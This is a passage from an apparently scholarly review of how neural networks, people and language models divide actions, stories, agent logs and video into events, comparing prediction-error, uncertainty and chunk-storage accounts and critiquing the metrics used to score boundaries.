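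Botvinick and Plaut (2006) reply in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On* that Cooper and Shallice mistook superficial implementation details for theoretical problems. They also argue that the critique underestimated what recurrent networks can compute and partly misdescribed how the two accounts are related. This is a reasonable answer to a claim that no recurrent network could behave flexibly, since the failure of one 50-unit network doesn't establish a limit on all of them. But the general power of recurrent networks doesn't show that one would learn this flexibility from the experience people have.

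The two sides also came closer together when Botvinick and Plaut agreed that action control involves two interacting systems, one for habits and one for goal-directed behaviour, and placed their network in the first. Their narrower claim is that a well-practised routine can run without explicit schemas, while a separate system may still use explicit goals to start or override it.

### Adding goals to the network

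*The Goal Circuit Model* (Cooper, Ruh and Mareschal, 2013) describes how a habit system and a goal system could work together, comparing them to a horse and its rider. The horse chooses each footstep and can follow a familiar road alone, but the rider can still turn it at a junction. An earlier paper, *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action*, had criticized the original network for its implausible training and its failure to explain goal-directed behaviour.

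The goal circuit model keeps the recurrent network and adds inputs for the current goals. At each step the network produces an action and predicts the next goals. Three routes influence the action: a direct route from the objects in view and in hand, one through the recurrent context, and one through the goals.

The network needs a special training procedure to become gradually less dependent on the goal inputs. If these inputs were always present and correct during training, ordinary learning would strengthen the connections from them, and the network would rely on them more. People, by contrast, need to attend less to a routine as it becomes familiar. Cooper and colleagues therefore gradually reduce the outside control during training. They report that the resulting model reproduces important aspects of the original network's behaviour, withstands noise, and accepts instructions through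 its goal units. They also designed it to reach a goal from different starting points, for instance when a packet is already open.

This is a middle position because only part of the structure is explicit. An observer can read the current goal, and changing it can redirect the model's behaviour, but the order of actions within a subtask is still spread across the network's connections. The designers chose to represent these goals, so the model isn't evidence that a network would develop them by itself.

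### Structure without a named unit

Botvinick and Plaut's network shows that competent behaviour does not prove explicit chunks. It carries out a task with clear parts, repeats a shared part in different contexts and makes errors at the transitions, yet it has no variable that stands for "add sugar". A researcher who saw only its actions could easily make the mistake of inferring a hierarchy of named units like Cooper and Shallice's. This matters for larger networks that predict actions, because researchers often start from the behaviour of those networks.

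A network without named units may still have structure. Botvinick and Plaut held the input constant at the end of the tea task's sugar sequence and gradually changed the hidden pattern towards the one for coffee. The output for putting down the spoon weakened, and the output for looking at the cream carton grew until it was the stronger of the two. So the context pattern affects the next action, even though no single unit represents the context. This intervention covers only one choice, but the runs with noise provide some evidence about longer sequences, because a disturbed pattern often led the network to carry out a complete part of the task at the wrong point.

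It is less clear whether these patterns count as implicit chunks. The patterns for a shared part resemble each other across contexts, so the part can be partly identified from them, which supports calling them chunks. But the network has no sharp division between steps inside a part and steps at its edge. Botvinick and Plaut argue that every step is a branch point to some degree. At transitions, very similar hidden patterns must produce different actions, so a small disturbance causes an error. Elsewhere the patterns are further apart, so it takes a larger disturbance. On this view, an apparent boundary in the behaviour is a step where the network is more vulnerable to disturbance, and that vulnerability varies continuously across steps.

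### Stable states in a deep network

The coffee network represents the whole task, its parts and its single steps in the same pool of hidden units. In a network with several layers, different layers might represent chunks of different lengths. Sarkar and Howard (2026) examined this in *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization*, using an artificial language with nine symbols, which they call letters. Three letters form a word, three words form a sentence, and two further groupings of three give sequences of 81 letters. They trained a network to classify whole sequences and gave it no labels for words or sentences.

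Each layer keeps a record of its recent input at many timescales, with more detail for the recent past than the distant past. The timescales are spaced by a constant ratio, which makes the network scale-invariant in the sense that slowing down the input shifts the pattern in this record without changing its shape. Sarkar and Howard gave every layer the same range of timescales rather than building in slow and fast layers.

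Sarkar and Howard measured how similar each layer's activations were at every pair of moments. Activations in the early layers changed rapidly with the individual symbols, while those in the deeper layers stayed similar for long stretches and then changed sharply. They write that these changes "seem to align" with word and sentence boundaries. They judged this from plots of similarity, which is weaker evidence than comparing a boundary score with a null model.

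They also measured how far back the input still affects each layer's response. They shuffled blocks of the sequence, put the responses back in the original order, and compared them with the responses to the intact sequence. For each layer, they found the block length at which the match fell to half its maximum. That length was about 1.2 letters in the first layer and about 113 in the fourth, slightly more than one complete sequence. This is clearer evidence that deeper layers combine information over longer periods, but a long memory doesn't by itself imply units with boundaries.

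There is also some evidence about what the units contain. Sarkar and Howard looked for the letters, words and longer groups that best predicted each artificial neuron's activity. A neuron in the first layer responded to letters, while one in the fourth responded to a particular long group, and this preference could be broken down into the shorter groups within the long one. They did not change the stable states to see whether the classification changed, so this is evidence about what the activations carry but does not show what controls the output.

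The artificial language also makes its boundaries unusually easy to find. Every word has three letters, so evenly spaced boundaries would match the word boundaries perfectly. The first letter is always from 1 to 3, the second from 4 to 6 and the third from 7 to 9. The network received no boundary labels, but each letter reveals its position in the word. A language with words of different lengths, and letters that can appear in any position, would be a harder test of whether the stable states follow the units themselves.

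## Can event boundaries be derived from prediction error?

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small recurrent network to predict each letter from the letters before it in a run of sentences with the spaces removed. The sentences were made from fifteen English words of varying length. The network's error was high at the first letter of a word, fell as the word went on, and rose again at the start of the next one. English readers would find the same letters hard to predict. After "kettl" there is little doubt about the next letter, but after "kettle" almost any letter could follow. The error is therefore a good clue to where the missing spaces belong, even though the training text didn't mark them.

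Prediction error is an imperfect clue to boundaries. It varies by degrees, so the number of boundaries depends on where the threshold is set. The error may also stay low between two words that usually occur together, because the pair becomes predictable. Training uses the error to adjust the network's connections, but the network doesn't use it while running, so a rise in error doesn't make it start a new chunk.

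### Event segmentation theory

In *Event Perception*, Zacks, Speer and colleagues (2007) propose that the brain uses a rise in prediction error to detect event boundaries. In their event segmentation theory, a viewer holds an event model, a representation in working memory of what is happening now, and uses it to predict what comes next. The model draws on long-term knowledge of how similar activities usually go. Most of the time it is closed to new sensory input, which keeps it stable when, for example, somebody briefly walks in front of the person being watched.

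The brain constantly compares its predictions with what happens. When the error rises sharply, it resets its model of the current event and briefly lets sensory input into the model. The model settles into a new stable state, predictions improve, and the brain closes the model to input again. The viewer perceives the stable periods as events and the short periods of change as boundaries.

Zacks and colleagues give the example of watching a man wash dishes. He scrapes a plate, puts it in the sink and takes another. While this continues, the viewer can predict more scraping from past experience, the man's rhythm and his apparent goal. After the last plate, none of these helps the viewer predict what he will do next, the predictions get worse, and the event model changes.

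According to the theory, people can use both large and small units because this mechanism runs at several timescales at once. A fine-grained event model resets after a small, brief rise in error, such as the one that comes when a person finishes washing a plate. A coarse model sums the error over a longer period and resets only after a large, sustained rise, such as the one at the end of the washing-up.

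In *Prediction error associated with the perceptual segmentation of naturalistic events* (2011), viewers of everyday films tried to predict what would happen five seconds later and found this harder around event boundaries. The theory predicts this result, but the result doesn't show that failed predictions cause the boundaries, because a change of activity could produce both.

### A network with a gate

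Reynolds, Zacks and Braver (2007), in *A computational model of event segmentation from perceptual prediction*, built the core of the theory into a neural network. The network receives the positions of 18 points on the body of an animated figure doing something simple, such as jumping jacks or chopping down a tree, and predicts their positions at the next moment. As in the coffee task, the current input is sometimes not enough to make the prediction, because two moments in a swing of the axe can look alike but lead to different movements.

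A separate pool of units serves as the event model and receives input only when prediction error jumps. During training, each action ran to completion before another was chosen at random. Prediction error was larger between actions than within them. The event-model units developed different stable patterns for different actions without labels, and these patterns improved the network's predictions.

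The first of these results was almost inevitable because the actions came in random order, so no system could have predicted which came next. The improvement in prediction is more informative because it shows that a stable pattern, replaced only after an error, can be useful to a network that has no other reason to form units. These units are partly explicit. Anyone can see when the gate opens, but working out which action a pattern stands for requires comparing it with other patterns.

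### Inferring which event is under way

The model in *Structured Event Memory* (Franklin, Norman and colleagues, 2020) also identifies the event. It keeps a library of small recurrent networks, one for each kind of event. At each step it can stay with the current network, switch to another, restart the current one, or add a new one. Restarting lets it treat washing a second plate as a new event of the same kind.

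To choose an option, the model multiplies each option's prior probability by how well its network predicted the scene. One setting raises the prior probability of the current event, and another controls how likely the model is to add a new kind of event. The following example uses invented numbers and leaves out restarting for simplicity.

| Option | Probability beforehand | Fit to the scene | Product | Share of total |
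|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay with scraping | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.016 | 31% |
| Switch to rinsing | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.030 | 59% |
| Add a new kind | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 10% |

The model switches to rinsing because rinsing explains the scene much better. If the man had dropped the plate, all three options might have fitted equally badly, and the model would then have stayed with scraping despite a very large error. So a boundary in this model depends on whether another event would have predicted better, and error alone is not enough. The current network's number also marks an explicit chunk by the definition used here, since anyone can read from it when the event starts, when it ends and what kind it is.

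In *Modeling human activity comprehension at human scale* (2024), Nguyen, Bezdek and colleagues tested the model on about 22 hours of film of actors doing everyday activities, such as making breakfast and grooming themselves. The original version used only a few of its networks for the whole collection. New networks started with random connections and predicted badly, and the prior probabilities favoured kinds of event that were already common. Inactive networks also had to predict from random input. Nguyen and colleagues corrected all three faults.

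The researchers trained the revised model once on each of 108 recordings, about 18 hours in all, and tested it on 20 others. People and software first extracted the actor's movements and the nearby objects from the video, and the researchers reduced this information to 30 numbers per scene. The model received these numbers instead of raw video and had to predict their values a third of a second ahead.

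The library of networks predicted better than a single network the size of one of its members. But a single network with twice as many hidden units did about as well as the library, and one with three times as many did better. So dividing knowledge into kinds of event may be an efficient way to predict, but good prediction doesn't require it. Botvinick and Plaut's coffee-making network led to a similar conclusion about action.

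### Error or uncertainty?

A model can be wrong without being uncertain, or the reverse. A viewer watching a man scraping plates may confidently expect him to scrape the next one, and makes a large error if he drops it instead. After the last plate, the viewer may be uncertain what comes next even before the man does anything.

Nguyen and colleagues compared prediction error with uncertainty by building versions of the model that reconsider the event only when one of these signals crosses a threshold. They measured error as the distance between the predicted and actual scene, and uncertainty as the variation among 32 predictions, each made with different random parts of the network removed. They compared the resulting boundaries with button presses from 30 viewers per film, using the rescaled correlation described earlier. For the null model, they shuffled each version's events but kept their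 lengths.

| When the model reconsiders the event | Agreement, from shuffled (0) to typical human (1) | Mean event length |
|---|---|---|
| At every step | 0.44 | 29.5 s |
| When uncertainty is high | 0.46 | 29.0 s |
| When error is high | 0.32 | 24.7 s |

All three versions did much better than chance, but the error-driven version did clearly worse than the other two. The gap remained when Nguyen and colleagues gave the error-driven and uncertainty-driven versions the same settings for staying with an event and adding new events. They never trained the models on human boundaries, though they chose settings that brought the number of boundaries close to the human median. They acknowledge that none of the versions matches people well. In the version that reconsiders at every step, about 36 percent of neighbouring boundaries were less than a second apart.

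The models also passed a test of whether they represent repeated actions consistently, which boundary scores don't measure. The same network often became active when different actors did the same thing in different rooms, and the models' events matched the scripted actions better than shuffled events did. The match was imperfect partly because the models used smaller units than the scripted actions, which lasted about 80 seconds on average.

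Uncertainty may supplement prediction error rather than replace it. In *Multiple event segmentation mechanisms in the human brain*, Nguyen, Etzel and colleagues (2026) scanned 45 people watching four of these films. They report that error-driven and uncertainty-driven boundaries each help predict where people see boundaries. Some changes in brain activity accompanied both kinds of boundary, while others accompanied only one. Event segmentation theory therefore seems right that worsening predictions are informative, but rising error may be only one of the relevant signals.

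### Three measures of surprise in text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so researchers can calculate several measures of prediction directly. Surprisal measures how improbable the actual word was:

surprisal = −log₂ *p*(actual word)

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is before the word arrives. It is the average surprisal of all the possible words, weighted by their probabilities:

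entropy = −Σ *p*(word) log₂ *p*(word)

Bayesian surprise measures how much the model's prediction changes after it reads a word. One version is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old prediction to the new one:

Bayesian surprise = Σ *p*old(word) log₂ [*p*old(word) / *p*new(word)]

Suppose a language contains only "cup", "water" and "phone", and a model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The next word arrives and the model makes a new prediction.

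| Word that arrives | Surprisal | New prediction (cup, water, phone) | Entropy of new prediction | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 3.32 bits | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.92 bits | 0 |
| phone | 3.32 bits | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.92 bits | 2.10 bits |
| cup | 0.32 bits | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.92 bits | 2.10 bits |
| cup | 0.32 bits | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.58 bits | 0.66 bits |

"Water" and "phone" are equally improbable, but only "phone" changes what the model predicts next, as it might if a call interrupted the coffee making. "Water" is like an odd choice of word in the middle of a scene. An expected word, such as "cup", can also change the prediction. *Neural surprise in somatosensory Bayesian learning* calls surprise at an improbable observation "puzzlement" and surprise that reflects a change in beliefs "enlightenment". It computes the second from beliefs about a hidden state instead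 of predictions about the next word.

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Event Segmentation In Story Listening Using Deep Language Models*, used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to calculate all three measures throughout three stories. They also asked people to mark event boundaries while listening, and used regression to relate the marks to the measures. The full results appeared in *Bayesian Surprise Predicts Human Event Segmentation in Story Listening* (2023). Boundaries were associated with brief increases in Bayesian surprise, but not with surprisal. According to Pauly and Schwan, Bayesian surprise also predicted boundaries better than entropy did.

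Kumar and colleagues interpret this as support for event segmentation theory, but whether it is depends on what "prediction error" means. Surprisal more literally measures the gap between what a model predicted and what happened, and it failed to predict event boundaries. Bayesian surprise measures how much the prediction itself changed. If researchers can choose which measure counts as error after seeing the results, the theory becomes harder to refute, so a fair test requires them to choose beforehand.

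A study of basketball viewers offers some independent support for the idea that changes of belief matter. In *Behavioral, Physiological, and Neural Signatures of Surprise during Naturalistic Sports Viewing*, Antony, Hartshorne and colleagues calculated surprise from changes in each team's probability of winning. Surprise that went against viewers' current beliefs about which team would win predicted where they divided the game into events.

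Predicting more than one word ahead may also help. In *Surprising narrative events elicit convergent responses in the brain*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2025) gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B two stories, one word at a time. At each point the model generated 30 possible continuations. They measured surprise as the dissimilarity between the model's internal vectors for these continuations and its vectors for the actual text. They then averaged this measure over each event and compared it with ratings from 30 listeners per story.

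With 20-word continuations, the model's surprise correlated with the listeners' at 0.38 in one story and 0.69 in the other. With one word, the correlations were 0.38 and −0.46, so the single-word measure was unreliable. For the first story, the 20-word measure also correlated at 0.32 with surprise estimated from other listeners' brain scans. These results show that the model's surprise tends to be higher for events that people find more surprising. But Zhang and colleagues divided the stories into 61 and 36 events by hand, and did not test whether surprise could locate the boundaries.

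In both projects, researchers calculated the signal from outside the language model. Neither GPT-2 nor Llama has a gate that opens when the signal rises, and a useful signal doesn't show that the network itself starts a new unit there. (Asking a language model outright for boundaries is a separate test.)

### Boundaries between equally predictable steps

In *Neural representations of events arise from temporal community structure*, Schapiro, Rogers and colleagues (2013) tested whether people perceive boundaries when every step is equally predictable. They assigned 15 abstract images to the points of a network and showed them in an order that followed the lines between points. The network has three clusters of five images. Every image has four neighbours, so on a random walk each possible next image has a probability of one in four. Surprisal and entropy are both two bits at every step, whether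 the walk stays in a cluster or leaves it.

In each cluster of five images, three connect to all four others and to none outside the cluster. Each of the other two connects to those three and to one image in another cluster. A random walk therefore stays in a cluster for ten steps on average.

*Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* reports that 30 participants, who never saw the graph, pressed a key whenever they felt a natural break in the sequence, and that they pressed more often when the sequence moved between clusters. Some sequences were random walks, in which images from the current cluster keep coming back, so a person could notice a new cluster because its images hadn't appeared for a while. Other sequences removed this cue by visiting each image exactly once.

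Schapiro and colleagues propose that events form around groups of items that predict one another. Two connected images in the same cluster share two or three neighbours, while two in different clusters share none. A network that learns to predict the next image can use similar internal patterns for images with similar successors, so its patterns for the images in a cluster become alike. They compare this to learning semantic categories, where "dog" and "cat" come to seem related because they appear among similar words. On this account, the groups define the boundaries, which are moves from one group to another.

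The experiment is strong evidence that people don't need a rise in surprisal or entropy to see a boundary. It is weaker evidence against Bayesian surprise, which varies between transitions in this graph. Suppose a viewer has learned the graph and spreads 5 percent of the probability evenly over all 15 images, to allow for the unexpected. Moving between connected images in the same cluster then changes the prediction by about 1.5 bits if they share three neighbours, or 2.9 bits if they share two. Moving to another cluster changes it by 5.9 bits, because all four likely successors are new. Bayesian surprise, the measure that best tracked boundaries in stories, would therefore also distinguish the clusters, for much the same reason that counting shared neighbours would.

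Shim, Mugisho and colleagues removed the unpredictability in a different way in *Generating event boundaries in memory without prediction error*. People watched a series of images divided into segments and reported whether each image had already appeared in the current segment. In one condition, a clock hand counted down to the next segment, so people could predict when the boundary would come. In the other, the hand appeared only when a new segment began.

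Afterwards, people remembered the order of two images better when both came from the same segment, and this advantage was about the same size in both conditions. At each predictable boundary, however, people still learned the length of the next segment from the clock, so Shim and colleagues made every segment six images long in later experiments. The advantage then appeared when the task required people to keep track of the segment, but not when they only had to compare each image with the one two places back. Shim and colleagues conclude that a boundary forms when people discard information they no longer need, whether or not the change surprises them. They note that people also expect the change when they walk through their own front door.

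This evidence concerns memory for order, and people asked to mark boundaries by pressing a button might mark them at different moments. Still, it suggests that a surprise can cause a boundary but isn't necessary for one. *Prediction error is out of context* (Güler, Serin and Günseli, 2025) similarly argues that the stability of the context matters more than prediction error in structuring memories.

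### Finding boundaries or storing chunks

Research on how people learn words from continuous speech has a parallel dispute. Elman's network suggests that learners find boundaries where prediction fails, and that words are whatever lies between them. PARSER, a model that Pierre Perruchet and Annie Vinter published in 1998, stores chunks without predicting anything. It reads syllables in small groups of random size and stores each group. A group grows stronger when it recurs and fades when it doesn't. PARSER then reads strong groups as single units in later input. Groups that straddle two words recur less often and disappear, so word boundaries are a by-product of storing chunks. The chunks are explicit because PARSER keeps them in a list that anyone can read.

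TRACX, which Robert French, Caspar Addyman and Denis Mareschal introduced in 2011, does something similar in a neural network. The network compresses two neighbouring items into a hidden layer and reconstructs them from it. If the reconstruction is accurate, the pair has probably occurred often in the input. The hidden pattern then stands for the whole pair at the next step, where the network combines it with the following item. TRACX also relies on an error, but one that measures whether a pair is familiar, not whether the network predicted the next item.

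The two approaches should give different results. Suppose many syllables can follow "ba", but "ku" occurs only after "ba". The next syllable is hard to predict from "ba", so a network that predicts forwards has a large error at "ku" and little basis for grouping the two. TRACX can still learn "ba-ku" as a familiar pair. Perruchet and Stéphane Desaulty found in 2008 that adults can use backward relations of this kind to find words.

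The approaches also make different predictions about parts of words. A network that learns only which syllable follows which should recognise a fragment of a word about as well as the whole word, if the transitions are equally reliable. In PARSER, whole words gain strength while their fragments fade. Ibrahima Giroux and Arnaud Rey tested this in 2009 by playing an artificial language to adults for either two or ten minutes. People recognised words better than parts of words only after ten minutes, as PARSER predicts.

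## Do language models place boundaries in text where people do?

In *Large language models can segment narrative events similarly to humans*, Michelmann, Norman and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, a larger successor to GPT-2, where one event in a story ends and the next begins. This is simpler than deriving boundaries from measures such as surprisal, which are calculated from a language model's word predictions.

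Michelmann and colleagues used transcripts of three recorded stories that people had already divided into events. They told GPT-3 to copy each story word for word and start a new line whenever one event ended and another began, describing an event as "an ongoing coherent situation". In a second version of the instruction, they asked for long events. GPT-3 sometimes strayed from the text when it copied long passages, so they supplied the stories in sections. *Topic Segmentation Using Generative Language Models* (2026) avoids copying by numbering the gaps between sentences and asking the model to list the gaps that are boundaries. Its human-labelled test set has only ten documents.

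A group of 205 people had listened twice to "Pieman", the shortest story, and marked event boundaries by pressing the space bar. Between 30 and 42 people had marked each quarter of "Monkey in the Middle", and ten had marked "Tunnel Under the World". Michelmann and colleagues averaged the presses for each story, smoothed the result and took its peaks as the consensus boundaries. They moved each boundary to the nearest gap between sentences. The distance between two divisions of a story is the share of these gaps where one has a boundary and the other doesn't.

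| Story | Consensus boundaries | GPT-3's events | Distance | GPT-3's long events | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieman, first listening | 19 | 23 | 0.255 | 14 | 0.223 |
| Pieman, second listening | 20 | 23 | 0.245 | 14 | 0.191 |
| Monkey in the Middle | 43 | 88 | 0.250 | 59 | 0.193 |
| Tunnel Under the World | 30 | 139 | 0.264 | 76 | 0.168 |

GPT-3 did better than chance in most of these comparisons. When Michelmann and colleagues shuffled the sentences but kept the number of boundaries the same, the distances were usually larger. The difference was not statistically significant for the long version of "Pieman" on the first listening, or for some repeat runs on "Pieman" and "Monkey in the Middle".

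The reported distances for "Pieman" are all multiples of 1/94, which implies that the story has 94 gaps where a boundary could fall. GPT-3's 23 boundaries must then have matched nine of the 19 consensus boundaries from the first listening, for an F1 of 0.43. Between four and five would match by chance. So GPT-3 responded to something that listeners also noticed, but it missed the other 10 consensus boundaries.

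Michelmann and colleagues also compared the probability that GPT-3 gave to starting a new line at each moment in the story with the share of listeners who pressed the bar at that moment. The logarithms of the two correlated at 0.31 and 0.36 for the two listenings of "Pieman", but only 0.09 for "Monkey in the Middle". GPT-3 worked from a transcript without the pauses and changes of tone that listeners heard, which could have hurt it, but it could also read ahead before deciding where an event ended, which could have helped.

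### Closer to the consensus than most people

The result that other researchers have repeated most is that GPT-3's event boundaries were closer to the consensus than the average listener's. On the first listening of "Pieman", GPT-3's average distance from the consensus over repeated runs was 0.261, and the average listener's was 0.281. For "Monkey in the Middle", the figures were 0.249 and 0.302. On the second listening of "Pieman", the difference was no longer significant, although GPT-3's long events were still closer than the average listener's. *The “Naturalistic Free Recall” dataset* advises other researchers that boundaries from careful prompting are more representative of the average rater than those from individual people.

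However, a program that marked no boundaries would do even better on the first listening. It would miss only the 19 consensus boundaries, for a distance of 19/94, or 0.20. On the second listening it would score 0.21, and GPT-3 does better than that only with long events. In "Tunnel Under the World", GPT-3 marks 139 boundaries and the consensus has 30, so at least 109 of GPT-3's boundaries cannot match. GPT-3's distance of 0.264 therefore implies more than 400 gaps, and marking nothing would score about 0.07.

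This happens because most gaps are not boundaries, so anyone who marks many of them gets a large distance. Listeners marked between 3 and 86 gaps the first time they heard "Pieman". Marking 86 would give a distance of at least 0.71, even if every mark made sense as a fine-grained boundary. The shuffling test keeps the number of boundaries fixed, which avoids this problem and makes it much better evidence than the comparison with individuals.

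### GPT-4 and twenty readers

In *Event segmentation applications in large language model enabled automated recall assessments*, Panela, Barnett and colleagues (2025) gave people and models the same written text. Twenty people read three passages of about 1,500 words from Trevor Noah's memoir *Born a Crime*, printed without paragraph breaks, and drew a line wherever one large event ended and another began. The researchers gave GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA 3.0 almost the same instruction as GPT-3 had received, and ran each model 20 times per passage at each of three temperature settings, which control how random the output is.

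The researchers correlated each reader's marks with the average of the other readers' marks, as Pauly and Schwan did, and then with the average of a model's 20 runs. At the two lower temperatures, GPT-4 marked about as many boundaries as people did, and readers generally agreed better with its average than with the other readers' average. LLaMA marked more boundaries than people at every temperature, and readers did not agree with it better than with each other. So the claim that people agree better with a model than among themselves holds for GPT-4 at some settings but not for language models in general.

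In a second comparison, Panela and colleagues repeatedly split the readers into two groups of ten and compared the first group with the second and with ten runs of a model. GPT-4 at low temperature again matched the first group better than the second group did. But this measure counts every place that anyone in a group marked, and divides the number of matches by the number of places in the shorter list. If two groups of readers marked 30 and 28 places and shared 17, they would score 0.61. If ten nearly identical model runs marked only 12 places between them, and ten of those were on the first group's list, the model would score 0.83 despite missing 20 of that group's 30 places. The statistical test also treats 100 random splits of the same 20 people as independent data points, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

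Another 11 people saw the passages with GPT-4's boundaries marked, along with identical marks near the middle of the events it had identified. They accepted GPT-4's boundaries with some confidence. On average, they rated the middle marks almost exactly halfway between confident acceptance and confident rejection.

Panela and colleagues also used the boundaries to score memory. After reading each passage, people retold it aloud. GPT-4 divided both the passage and the retelling into events, and a second model turned each event into a vector, with similar vectors for texts with similar meanings. The score for an event in the passage was the highest correlation between its vector and that of any event in the retelling. These scores correlated with human ratings at between 0.52 and 0.64, depending on which model produced the vectors. The method is therefore useful for scoring recall, but this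 result is weak evidence that the boundaries are right. The scores depend mostly on the vectors, so cutting both texts into equal parts might give similar scores.

### Why a consistent program can beat most readers

A consensus leaves out boundaries that only one or two people marked. A program that consistently places its boundaries near the consensus can therefore agree with each person more closely than people agree with one another. Suppose three readers and a program each mark three boundaries in a story with 20 gaps where a boundary could go. The consensus is the set of gaps that at least two readers marked.

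| | Gaps marked | Distance from consensus | Average distance from the other readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 2, 5, 10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Reader 2 | 5, 8, 15 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Reader 3 | 10, 12, 15 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Program | 5, 10, 15 | 0 | 0.10 |

The program agrees with each reader better than any two readers agree with each other, and it matches the consensus perfectly. It could do this without understanding the story, by starting a new event at every sentence that opens with a phrase such as "the next morning", because most readers responded to those phrases. The readers all understood the story but divided it in their own ways. Reader 1, for example, may have marked gap 2 because a character changed her mind there, and a program that relied on opening phrases could not find that boundary.

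Consensus still reflects how strong a boundary seems to people. In a study of film viewers, *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts* reports that boundaries marked by more people also seemed stronger to a separate group. Panela and colleagues found that more readers had marked the boundaries that a model also placed than the ones the models missed. This supports using GPT-4 to find the strongest boundaries in a text. To show that it divides stories as people do, researchers would need stories in which phrases that usually signal a boundary are misleading. For instance, "the next morning" might appear in a conversation about last year's holiday, where nothing in the current scene has changed.

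### Attention to words that signal a change

A 2024 workshop paper, *Attention Redistribution During Event Segmentation In Large Language Model*, examines a model's attention during this task. Attention is the part of a transformer that controls how much information each position takes from earlier positions. While the model divided stories into events, it gave more attention to words that signalled a possible change of time, place, object or goal, and less to other words.

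People also tend to see boundaries at such changes, so the finding makes it less likely that the model starts new lines arbitrarily. But the shift in attention could be a response to the instruction to identify events, and might not occur when the model processes the story without it. High attention to a word also doesn't show that the word caused the boundary. A researcher could test that by blocking attention to "the next morning" and checking whether the boundary disappears, then doing the same with an equally prominent phrase that doesn't mark a change.

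### Reasoning traces and agent logs

People want to divide reasoning traces, the long texts that language models write while working towards an answer. *TRACES* (2026) lists four common ways to do this, from splitting at each sentence to having another model choose the steps, and finds no agreed definition of a step. According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), most researchers cut at every blank line, which can split a piece of code or a derivation in the middle. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) defends this practice but concedes that direct evidence for any way of dividing traces "remains limited".

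When researchers check their divisions, they often compare one program's output with another's. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) divides 545 reasoning traces at marker words such as "now" and reports that 91.5 percent of the resulting units match a division by OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. GPT-5 Mini also helped choose the marker words, so the two divisions are not independent. *StepWiser* (2025) trains a model to divide its own reasoning, using examples that another language model divided.

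There is better evidence for agent logs. An agent here is a language model that works through a task by issuing commands and reading the results, and its log records those actions. *AgentPProf* (Zheng, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to divide 405 logs of programming tasks in which people had marked 2,948 stages. GPT-5.6 Sol did not see the human labels. It could nest short units inside longer ones and revise its boundaries before finishing.

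Zheng and colleagues scored the result in two ways. Boundary F1 counts only exact matches. For each action, B-cubed F1 compares the group the model put it in with the group people put it in. Precision is the share of the model's group that people also grouped with that action, and recall is the share of the human group that the model included.

| Method | B-cubed F1 | Boundary F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.764 | 0.480 |
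| Statistical method without a language model | 0.663 | 0.266 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model | 0.650 | 0.257 |
| One unit per step in the original log | 0.361 | 0.246 |

GPT-5.6 Sol did best on both measures, but B-cubed makes its boundaries look more accurate than they are. In the coffee routine, moving both coarse breaks one step later would reduce the boundary F1 to 0 but leave the B-cubed F1 at 0.74. Both scores are useful, since a developer who wants to know which stage used most of the budget can tolerate a boundary that is one step off.

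Zheng and colleagues say that most of the remaining error comes from dividing stages too finely. Some units must also combine actions from different stages, because B-cubed precision was 0.793 and would be 1 if every unit fell inside one human stage. On another set of logs, from desktop computer tasks, the same instruction produced units that were too coarse, and B-cubed F1 fell to 0.448. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples scored 0.816 on the same logs. The right granularity evidently depends on what the annotators wanted, and one general instruction doesn't convey that.

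Other projects test whether people or models agree about the content of a unit. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), three language models labelled the actions in ten logs, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.759. This figure covers only the 523 stretches that all three marked, so it may leave out disagreements about where a stretch began or ended. *TraceGraph* (2026) asked annotators whether pairs of steps belonged together. One annotator grouped two views of the same file but separated reading a project's history from editing its code.

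### An answer about boundaries is an output

GPT-5.6 Sol divided finished logs from other models. *CodeTracer* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, collected the logs from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. Even a perfect division would show only that a reader can find stages in a log. The model that produced the log may have chosen each command without representing a stage, just as Botvinick and Plaut's network made coffee without a unit for adding sugar.

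The story experiments have the same limit, because GPT-3 and GPT-4 were asked to identify events when they were given the story. Their answers support only the first of the four claims about chunks, that a model can name boundaries.

An agent that announces each phase while it works gives stronger evidence that it uses those phases. *Trajectories That Segment Themselves* (2026) describes 904 logs from agents told to declare each new phase of their work. In the logs with usable phases, only one of 45,587 commands came before the agent's first declaration, so the agents were not adding the phases at the end. Another model checked whether the phases made sense, but it examined only 50 of them, and no person checked any.

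Once an agent has written a declaration, it reads that declaration before choosing its next command. The declaration could therefore guide the rest of the phase, or the agent might issue the same commands without it. An experimenter could help distinguish these possibilities by replacing "find the cause of the error" with "write the tests" partway through a run, like overwriting the stage variable in the coffee example, and checking whether the agent's later commands change.

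## Do video models place boundaries where people do?

Programs that divide video into events usually look for changes in the picture, because a film has no phrases such as "the next morning" to mark a new event. One common method compares every frame of a clip with every other frame and needs no human labels. *UBoCo* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced it to event boundary detection, and Kang and colleagues used a simpler version in their 2026 study of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

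### From similar frames to boundaries

The simpler version has four steps.

1. The program takes four frames per second from the clip. An image-recognition network turns each frame into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar pictures.
2. The program measures the similarity between every pair of embeddings and enters the results in a square matrix.
3. It slides a small grid of weights, called a contrast kernel, along the diagonal of the matrix. At each moment, the kernel adds up the similarities between frames on the same side of that moment and subtracts the similarities between frames on opposite sides.
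4. It marks a boundary wherever the resulting score reaches a peak.

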